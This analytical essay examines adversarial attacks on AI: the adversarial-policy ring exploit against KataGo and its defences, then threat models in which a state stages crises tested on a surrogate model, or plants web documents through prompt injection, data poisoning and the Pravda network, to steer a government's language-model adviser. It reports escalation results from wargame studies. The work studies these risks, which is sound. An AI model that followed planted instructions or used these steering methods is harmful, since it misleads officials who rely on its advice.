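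Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimate over the positions already examined after move $c$, $p(c)$ is the network's probability for $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of positions examined after $c$, and $N$ is the number examined from the current position, including that position itself. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first favours moves with good estimates so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely explored.

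KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, and plays better than any human when it examines more than about 128 positions per move.

### Training the attacker

The researchers froze one version of KataGo, so that it stopped learning, and had a new network play against it over and over. The new network started from random weights. It learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. If $w(a, f)$ is the probability that strategy $a$ beats program $f$, the training searches for

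$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \; w(a, f)$$

The rules of Go take the place of the budget $e$ that limits how far an attacker may change a photograph.

A normal Go program, when it searches ahead, assumes that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The attacker's search instead predicts KataGo's moves by sampling from the probabilities given by a copy of KataGo's network. The attacker can therefore plan to exploit a blunder that KataGo is likely to make, even if a sensible player would avoid it. The researchers let the attacker run the copy on any position but not use its weights. This is less than white-box access, but much more than an ordinary chatbot user gets.

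Even this copy predicted KataGo imperfectly, because it chose moves without searching, while the real KataGo searched before it moved. The attacker sometimes trapped a group and delayed capturing it, wrongly predicting that KataGo would not defend it. Wang and colleagues examined five games in which the attacker had lost from a winning position through this or similar mistakes. A version of the attacker that also simulated KataGo's search, and so used more compute, found the right move in all five. In two of them, it needed to simulate only ten positions per reply.

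A network with random weights would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn little. The attacker therefore trained first against an early, weak version. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and then to versions that searched more deeply.

The first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass when passing ended the game and lost it under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers added a handwritten rule limiting when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule could force KataGo to make a move that killed its own stones, and another attacker learned to set up positions where this happened.

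Wang and colleagues produced their main attacker by repeating the training against the patched KataGo. This took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or about three weeks on a hundred of them. They estimate that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker was winning 94% of its games after about half of that training.

### Deeper search and human opponents

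The main attacker also beat KataGo without the patch, at every depth of search the researchers tried.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by ten percentage points or more. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so it is not a practical defence.

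More search did help in some positions. The researchers took ten in which KataGo had made the losing move after examining 1,600 positions, and it found a winning move in eight of them when it could examine 500,000. In five positions from games it had lost at a million positions per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after examining a billion. Part of the reason may be that the attacker had trained against deep search and learned to set traps that close later. Its traps took an average of 8.4 moves to close against KataGo at ten million positions per move, compared with 6.4 at the shallower setting.

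Although the attacker beats KataGo, it is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a novice's rating. The researchers had therefore not simply trained a stronger Go program, because a program stronger than KataGo, which beats professionals, would not lose to novices.

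### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The attacker begins by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, eventually forming a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside, trapping it between those stones and the small group inside. KataGo could still save the ring, for example by capturing the small group, but it plays elsewhere, and the attacker captures the whole ring and wins.

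In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. Until move 189, it could still have saved its ring of stones with moves that the expert thought a person with a few months' experience might find. In most of the games it lost, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

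To check that the ring was responsible, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. Breaking the ring this way did not affect the best move or the fate of any group, yet KataGo's assessment changed dramatically. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this kind have trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal play.

### Other programs, and a human who learned the trick

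Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without retraining, on two other programs that play better than humans. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, so the attack did transfer, but its win rate was far below the 97% it achieved against the surrogate. The attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and the predictions were often wrong.

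The attack transferred far better when a person played it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games until he could reproduce its strategy. He then won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo that someone outside the team ran on a public server, where it was the strongest program available. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes him as a strong amateur and notes that he had no computer help during these games. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. He also beat Leela Zero when it searched 100,000 positions per move, though Wang and colleagues give no win rate for that program.

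Other players have since used the ring against more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. They could do this because the team had worked out the attack on a program that anyone can download. Pelrine probably succeeded largely because he understood why the ring works, so he could adjust his plan to each opponent's responses. An intelligence service could likewise use a surrogate to find a type of mistake that its analysts then learn to provoke.

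### Three defences against new attackers

Wu responded to the attack in December 2022 by having KataGo start 0.08% of its training games from selected positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that version, and its win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

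Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own against attackers trained specifically to beat each one. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones. The last column gives the attacker's training, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the defender's. The original attacker is listed at 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of KataGo's training.

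| Defender | Positions per move | Best attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
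| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu's approach worked well against attacks he had already seen. One attacker beat the December 2023 version without using a ring. It lured KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search. Wu added examples of this attack and of a new ring attack to the training. Against the May 2024 version, the first attacker's win rate fell to zero and the new ring attacker's fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then needed only 293 more processor-days, about three days on a hundred processors, to train the ring attacker that won 75%.

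The researchers' first defence automated this contest between attacker and defender. Starting from the 2022 version, they trained KataGo against the current attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated the cycle nine times. The final program lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker, trained against this final program, won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The defence made attackers harder to train and made search more useful, but it did not stop the attacks.

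For the other defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. A transformer can relate distant points directly. They trained one from scratch through self-play until it was about as strong as top human players, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games. The 467% in the table overstates the compute needed to adapt the attack, because most of that compute went into the original attacker. The retraining took about 410 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

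Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only itself may never gain by building or attacking a ring, so its training may never correct its mistakes in evaluating rings. They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, although they accept that a much deeper transformer might do better.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable.

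In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. If defenders could find attacks with less computing, they could train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one method that might help, MADRID, which doesn't have to train an opponent before it searches for situations in which a game-playing program fails. But attackers could also use a search that takes less computing.

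A defence can also look strong because its testers used the wrong attackers. In work outside Go, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. Most of the settings that produced the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence did not produce attackers that were among the strongest against another. Someone who tuned an attacker on the first defence and reused its settings on the second could easily overestimate the second defence.

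### Average skill and the worst case

KataGo's reputation rested on how it did against the opponents it normally met. An attacker cares about the opponent it does worst against. If $D$ is the usual mix of opponents, the two measures of KataGo's success are

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\big[\,1 - w(a, f)\,\big], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{a}\,\big[\,1 - w(a, f)\,\big]$$

Searching 4,096 positions per move, the 2022 version of the program scored close to 100% against humans but 2.7% against an opponent trained against a copy of it. A better attacker may exist, so 2.7% is an upper limit on its score against the strongest possible attacker.

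The same gap can occur in a decision-support system. Suppose an AI adviser gives bad advice on one question in a thousand. An agency that tests it on past cases will find it reliable, and it is, as long as nobody is choosing the questions. A rival that can find the bad question and create the situation it describes will make the system give bad advice far more often than the agency expects from its test. A higher average score may not help, since KataGo already played far better than humans when it lost to a trap that beginners can avoid.

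Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for systems with human supervisors. A program meets it if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. KataGo fails, because an amateur who took over in time would save the ring. This is partly reassuring for officials, who may be able to spot an AI adviser's mistake by looking at the evidence themselves. But they would have to know when to look, and a program gives them no warning if it still puts its chance of winning at 99% one move before it loses the ring.

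The win rates are weak evidence of how vulnerable AI advisers are. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go ought to favour the defender, since the attacker has few legal moves to choose from and the program is far better than any human. An AI adviser reads open-ended text and has neither advantage. In other respects, though, preparing the attack was much easier in Go than it would be for a state targeting an AI adviser.

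Go's rules are fixed, so a move has the same effect in rehearsal as in the real game, and nobody disputes who won. A government can respond to a crisis in ways that no rehearsal included. A state also has to guess what else its opponent knows, whereas an attacker in Go doesn't, because both players see the whole board.

The attacker also played about a million training games against the program it had to beat, or earlier versions of it. A state that rehearses on a surrogate is closer to the position of the attacker when it played Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without having trained against them. The attacker won about one game in twenty, though that figure can't be applied to AI advisers either. A Go player also sees hundreds of replies that show whether a plan is working, and every game ends with a score. Pelrine could see that KataGo was not responding to the danger to its ring, whereas a state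 that stages a crisis may get no such feedback.

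## Crisis scenarios designed to steer a language-model adviser

A state can try to steer another government's AI adviser by staging real events, such as sending ships towards a disputed reef or recalling an ambassador, which that government's analysts then describe to the adviser. This is an attack because the attacker first tests descriptions of possible events on a similar model, then stages the ones that led to the recommendation it wants.

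### The search on the surrogate

Let $A$ be the set of actions that the attacker can really take or stage within its budget of fuel, time and risk. An action $a$ leaves observable traces $o$, such as satellite pictures, radio traffic and news reports. The attacker can't choose these exactly, because clouds may hide a ship and journalists may ignore a statement. The adviser reads the traces together with its standing instructions $p$ and its other files $s$, both of which the attacker has to guess. If $t$ is the recommendation that the attacker wants, its search on the surrogate $g$ is

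$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{o \mid a}\; \mathbb{E}_{p,\,s}\Big[\Pr\big(g(p, s, o) = t\big)\Big]$$

The formula contains a probability because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The attacker estimates this probability by running the surrogate repeatedly and counting how often it recommends $t$.

An attacker designing a crisis scenario has to search by trial and error, because real actions can't be adjusted as finely as the pixels in a photograph, where an attacker can calculate which tiny changes help. It has to write down candidate scenarios, test each one on its own model, keep the best and try variations on them. It could vary the timing, the order of events, the number of ships or the tone of a public statement.

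The attack takes a manageable amount of computing. Testing 200 candidates against 125 combinations of guesses about the defender's system, with five runs each, takes 125,000 answers. That is about a third of the roughly 380,000 answers that Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected from eight models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* to study how they handle nuclear policy.

Models can also help write the candidate scenarios. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations automatically. The US Air Force has explored running wargames thousands of times to improve its strategies, according to *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024). Both projects have ordinary uses in training and planning, but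 a state that can generate and run simulations in bulk already has most of what it needs to search for scenarios that steer an adviser.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A state wants a rival's AI adviser to recommend withdrawing a naval patrol from a disputed reef. It writes several hundred scenarios that it could stage with its coast guard, fishing fleet and foreign ministry, and runs them on a surrogate. The best one produces the recommendation in 60% of runs. On the real adviser, which has different instructions and files, the same scenario would produce it in 30% of runs. Officials accept the adviser's recommendation 70% of the time, so the scenario works with probability

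$$0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.21$$

If the state had picked a scenario without a search, the real adviser would give the recommendation in 10% of runs, and the attack would work 7% of the time. The search triples the chance of success, but the attack still fails about four times in five.

If the state accepted the surrogate's 60% without adjusting it, it would expect a 42% chance of success, twice the true figure. If it required at least a one in three chance to go ahead, it would send its ships when it should have kept them in port.

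The calculation also assumes that officials accept the advice as often after a staged crisis as after any other. They might accept it less often if the staged events looked odd enough to make them check the evidence.

### Why the best candidate disappoints

An attacker who picks the best of many candidate scenarios should expect a drop like the one from 60% to 30%, and luck can account for much of it. Suppose the attacker tests 100 scenarios ten times each, and each has a true success rate of 30%. There is about a 99% chance that at least one will succeed six or more times. The attacker would pick that scenario and believe it had a success rate of at least 60%, even though it was no better than the other 99.

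Real models can answer the same question differently from run to run. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. In 24% of their questions about escalation, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. For DeepSeek's model the figure was 42%, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from such mixed questions. A ranking of scenarios based on five runs of that model would therefore be partly due to chance.

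The attacker can correct this mistake cheaply by running the winner another hundred times. More runs on the same surrogate won't correct a second mistake, which is that the winner may exploit a quirk of that surrogate. Let $r_g$ be a scenario's true success rate on the surrogate and $r_f$ its rate on the target. If the candidates have the same average rate $m$ and the same spread on both models, and the two rates are related roughly linearly, then

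$$\mathbb{E}[\,r_f \mid r_g\,] = m + \rho\,(r_g - m)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' rates across the candidates. The invented example fits this formula if the average is 10% and the correlation is 0.4, since 10 + 0.4 × (60 − 10) = 30. With a correlation of 0.8 the target's rate would be 50%, and with no correlation it would be 10%, which means that the search would have achieved nothing. The Go attacker, which trained against KataGo and won far fewer games against other programs, suffered from the same problem.

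The attacker can estimate this loss by keeping a second model out of the search and testing only the winning scenario on it. If the attacker tests 50 near-winners on the second model and picks the best, that model becomes part of the search, and the attacker needs a third for the estimate. Testing on more public models won't reveal what is in the defender's files, however. The search favours scenarios that fit the attacker's guesses about those files, and some of the guesses will be wrong.

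A larger search makes the overstatement worse but is still worth doing as long as the correlation is above zero. In the invented example, the attacker gets half the effect they expected, which is still three times what they would get without a search.

### Crisis simulations from 2024

The attack works only if the adviser's recommendations depend on details that the attacker can change. Most of the evidence on this comes from crisis simulations, in which researchers describe an international crisis to a model and record what it does or advises.

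Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns. The copies chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and the researchers converted these choices into an escalation score. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting scenarios: a neutral one, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

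The models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn. The opening scenario affected the score less than the choice of model did. GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 after the neutral opening and 21.9 after the invasion, while Claude 2 averaged 4.8 and 6.7. An attacker who could choose only among these openings would gain little, and would gain more by finding out which model the defender used.

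In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth had five models advise a US president, in their own words, on a crisis with China over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same question, measured how much each pair differed in meaning, and repeated this 20 times for each model. Each model's answers differed by more than changes in vocabulary or word order could explain. One answer from GPT-4 proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, while another proposed $200 million for automated defences and authorised non-lethal force.

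The researchers then set the temperature (which controls randomness) of the four OpenAI models to zero and reworded the question in 20 ways that kept its meaning. The advice still varied between wordings, though less than it had when they repeated the same question at the normal temperature.

This sensitivity does not obviously help an attacker. Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much the advice varied but did not test whether anyone could push it in a chosen direction. The analyst who consults the adviser also chooses how to word the question. If wording alone can change the answer, attackers need a scenario that works under many wordings they can't see. Even with such a scenario, the analyst's single run may still give advice the attackers didn't want.

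### The same change tested on newer models

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows more directly how the facts of a crisis affect a recommendation. Nine models advised Alpha, an invented nuclear power competing for a resource with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. Touchent presented the contest as a board game, fixed the first nine rounds and asked each model for Alpha's final move. A nuclear launch would guarantee victory, and Beta could not retaliate. The situations differed in how much of the resource each side held. For six of the models, the table gives the share of 30 runs in which each recommended a launch when Touchent asked in English.

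| Model | Alpha ahead (55% to 10%) | Level (30% each) | Alpha behind (10% to 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 93% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 33% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If Beta wanted to avoid a strike and could let Alpha catch up, a rehearsal on Opus would have suggested that an even split was safe, because Opus never recommended a launch in that situation. But Sonnet, from the same company and with the same version number, recommended one in 93% of runs. If Alpha's adviser had been GPT-5.2, the concession would have made no difference. Touchent set out to compare languages, so this test of transfer is incidental and covers only three situations. But it shows that a change in the facts can move one model's advice by 90 percentage points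 and leave another's unchanged.

In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, deadlines affected some models' escalation more than others'. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. Payne scored escalation on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was about 850 in both.

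An attacking state could create a real deadline by issuing an ultimatum. It would conclude that deadlines matter enormously if it rehearsed on GPT-5.2, but that they hardly matter if it rehearsed on Claude. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the apparent effect.

The games also suggest that these models are easier to provoke than to intimidate. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. This is discouraging for a state that, like the one in the invented example, wants an adviser to recommend a withdrawal. However, the models were playing leaders who wanted to win, and a model acting as an adviser may be more willing to recommend restraint. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, where models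 advised a state, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate in 58% of its answers.

In one of Payne's games, a series of moves misled Gemini, although nobody had searched for moves that would. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini cited its opponent's record of threatening more than it carried out and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had built up this reputation on purpose. A state could build such a reputation deliberately, for example by holding several harmless exercises before a real attack, and could use a surrogate model to estimate how many exercises it needs.

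### Small average effects

Jensen and colleagues tested smaller changes on more scenarios. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each, the models chose from a fixed set of actions to recommend to a named country. The researchers compared each escalation scenario with versions that had added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the added sentences mentioned a strategic strike, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The share did not change significantly for any of the other five models.

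An attacker controls only part of that change. Its actions can make a country's survival seem to be at stake, but the defender's own staff would have to suggest a nuclear strike. The attacker also can't alter which country the model is advising, and this produced the largest differences in the benchmark. The eight models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States.

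These averages may understate what an attacker could achieve by searching for the scenarios with the largest changes. An average increase of 8 points across 76 scenarios could come from a slight change in all of them, or from a complete reversal in about six and no change in the rest.

Other work found that models changed their tone but rarely took drastic action. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that models took more risks in geopolitical scenarios that described the situation as a loss, with two exceptions. But in three scenarios written in English, they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. In a civilian scenario about a championship, they chose the comparable high-risk option 85.6% of the time when facing a loss. The paper attributes the difference to caution triggered by the vocabulary of diplomacy and border disputes. If that is right, an attacker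 who wants a reckless recommendation has to overcome this caution, while one who wants delay or restraint may benefit from it.

An attacker also has to compare its scenario with a crisis it has not manipulated. In the simulations described in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both models and human participants generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. If a state staged an incident and its surrogate model then recommended tougher measures, the model might have done so without the incident.

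### Instructions the attacker cannot see

A standing instruction from the defender can change the advice more than the attacker's actions do. In the situation where Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs. The rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to write all analysis in English. It was 37% when the instruction called for Japanese analysis but the question stayed in English, and 7% when the question was also in Japanese.

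An attacker who rehearsed without an instruction setting the language of analysis could be wrong by more than 50 percentage points, even with exactly the right model. The attacker would also struggle to think of varying this instruction, because it appears to have nothing to do with nuclear strategy. The effect doesn't carry over to every model, since five of the nine recommended a launch in most runs whatever language Touchent used.

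The broader set-up matters even more. Touchent tested DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, as did Jensen and colleagues. Under Touchent's instructions, the two models recommended a nuclear launch in 83% to 100% of runs in English. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation. Touchent told the models that they were in an academic game, that their leaders expected to win and that the other side could not retaliate. The benchmark described crises between states, offered five options and gave no such order to win. An attacker testing how readily either model recommends a strike could therefore get almost any result, depending on how it set up the scenario.

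Secret instructions therefore offer a defender some protection. They also mean the defender can't rely on published tests of the same base model to predict what its own adviser will recommend. Jensen and colleagues similarly call for separate tests of any model that an organisation runs with its own instructions, documents and tools.

### The Arctic wargame

In the invented example, a surrogate for the adviser helps the attacker with only the first half of the calculation. To estimate the 70%, the attacker also has to predict how officials will respond, and it might try to use a language model for that too. Caballero and Jenkins relay a report that China has used Baidu's chatbot to predict human behaviour on the battlefield.

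A wargame held by George Mason University's National Security Institute in November 2025 gives some idea of how well this works. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, in which a model that the institute calls ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. After the game's five turns, the attachés and four outside experts on Russia assessed the model's play.

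They found it coherent. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged video footage that presented the inspection as aggression. This split the attachés between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument. A state looking for scenarios that might divide an alliance could presumably get them from a model in the same way.

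However, the model was too rational to be a realistic stand-in for Russia's leaders. It never made a nuclear threat, and the experts found that it lacked the volatility and brinkmanship they associate with the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the model's training and partly to the institute's instructions, which penalised escalation and did not mention the president's temperament. The model also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

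Some participants felt the model kept up its pressure whatever NATO did. Its instructions told it to adjust each ministry's influence as events unfolded, but the adjustments were too small to change its behaviour noticeably. This suggests that detailed instructions can make a model less responsive to events, which would make an adviser harder to steer. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single game in which an older model played the adversary. Still, the game gives an attacker reason to doubt a language model's prediction of what a real official will do with the advice.

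### The untested step

None of these experiments searched for a crisis scenario that steers one model and then tested it on another. The claim that such a scenario would steer a government's AI adviser is therefore an inference from separate findings that altered images and some jailbreaks transfer between models, and that the facts of a crisis can change a model's recommendation. The crisis simulations give reasons to doubt this inference. Models respond differently to the same change in a scenario, and instructions that the attacker can't see can outweigh the change entirely.

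Jensen and colleagues found that 27 of the 28 pairs among their eight models differed significantly in their answers on escalation. These baseline differences don't determine how well scenarios transfer between models. One model might choose nuclear options twice as often as another while both rank the scenarios in the same order. The correlation $\rho$ would then be high, and searching for effective scenarios on either model would help an attacker against the other.

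The researchers have published their scenarios and answers, so anyone could make a first estimate of $\rho$ by ranking the 76 escalation scenarios by one model's answers and checking whether the top few also stand out on the other seven. This would be a mild test, because nobody wrote those scenarios to steer a model. A fuller test would search for a scenario that steers one model, rerun it to check that the result wasn't luck, and then try it on other models with unfamiliar instructions and extra documents. It would also need a comparison group of randomly picked scenarios, because the benefit of searching is the difference between the chosen scenario's effect and theirs. Until someone runs such a test, the 30% in the invented example could just as well be 12% or 50%.

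### Wartime deception without a copy

States have long staged events to mislead each other's analysts. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England under General Patton. They gave it dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, and double agents reported on it to Germany. The Allies wanted the German command to believe that the main invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. German commanders already thought this likely, and they kept strong forces there for weeks after the Normandy landings began.

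The planners who tried to deceive German intelligence could study the enemy's habits and ask their own officers to play the part of a German analyst. They could not show one analyst the same evidence a thousand times with small variations, because a person would remember the earlier attempts. An attacker with a surrogate model can do this, since the model starts afresh on each run. The attacker can then measure the model's existing assumptions and find which combination of signals best reinforces them. If the surrogate behaves enough like the target, the attacker can also discard plans that would have failed.

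The Allies had advantages that a state attacking an AI adviser may lack. Their codebreakers read enough German messages to see that the deception was working, and the planners could adjust the story over several months. The German analysts and their files also stayed the same from week to week, whereas a vendor or ministry can replace a model or change its instructions overnight.

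## Misleading text planted in the documents an adviser reads

Publishing a false report is much cheaper than staging a naval incident. If an AI adviser retrieves documents from the internet, an attacker can put the report online and hope the system fetches it when an official asks a question.

Planted text can mislead an adviser in three ways. The simplest is false content, as when a page wrongly reports that a town has fallen and the model repeats this as fact. Prompt injection means planting text that the model treats as an instruction, such as a hidden command to leave a certain company out of its summary. Data poisoning means planting text in the model's training data, which changes the model itself, so the text can affect answers even when the system never retrieves the page.

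False content and prompt injection work only if the document gets through the whole workflow. Someone has to collect it, the system has to retrieve it, the model has to use it in the way the attacker wants, and the result has to reach an official:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{collected}) \times \Pr(\text{retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{used}) \times \Pr(\text{passed on})$$

Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. With invented values of 50%, 10%, 60% and 50%, a single page has a 1.5% chance of succeeding. A surrogate model mainly helps the attacker estimate the third value. The attacker can improve the odds of passing the first two steps by publishing more pages. If each of 100 pages had an independent 5% chance of reaching the model, at least one would reach it about 99% of the time, and the overall chance of success would rise to about 30%. In practice the pages are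 not independent, because a filter that blocks one site in a network will probably block the others.

### Publication and collection: the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group, links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes none of its own.

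In its March 2025 report, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites publishing about 3.6 million articles a year. Its later count, cited in Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA*, was 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025. The sites often carry the same story. In early February 2026, more than twenty published an unsupported claim about a call between Ukraine's president and Belgium's prime minister, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

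Few people seem to read these sites, so researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspected that the intended audience is AI systems. They named the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they call influencing AI systems a "potential intent" because they infer it from the network's behaviour.

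Before publishing a story, an attacker can give drafts to a public chatbot and keep the version whose main claim the chatbot repeats most often. But the attacker can't test whether the defender will collect the story. For example, the developers of one European model removed the network's domains from their training data, but outsiders know this only because *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the filter. An intelligence agency has no reason to publish its own list of excluded domains.

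A domain filter also fails if the story moves to other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited the Pravda network's pages. The research group ISD identified 919 outside sites that linked to the network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025. An attacker can track this spread but can't see which of these pages end up in a government's files.

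### Retrieval and topics with little coverage

Many retrieval systems convert the question and every stored document into lists of numbers and fetch the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. Others send the question to a search engine. In both cases, a planted page has to rank above genuine pages on the same subject.

The attacker can rehearse this on any chatbot that searches the web. The rehearsal might be fairly realistic for the Gemini service on GenAI.mil, which uses cached Google results, but it would be much less so for a system that searches an agency's own files. The attacker also has to guess what question the system will be asked, and can't see the secret reports that the system might fetch along with the planted page.

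A planted page is most likely to succeed on a topic that reliable sources barely cover, which researchers call a data void. The think tank Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation) for placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots retrieve it. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) summarises its study of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda outlet separate from the Pravda network. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% explicitly rejected them.

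### How often chatbots repeat the network's claims

In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. When NewsGuard tested five of the network's stories in January 2026, chatbots repeated them as true in half the cases.

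*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited one of the network's sites. Only four answers used such a site to support a false claim.

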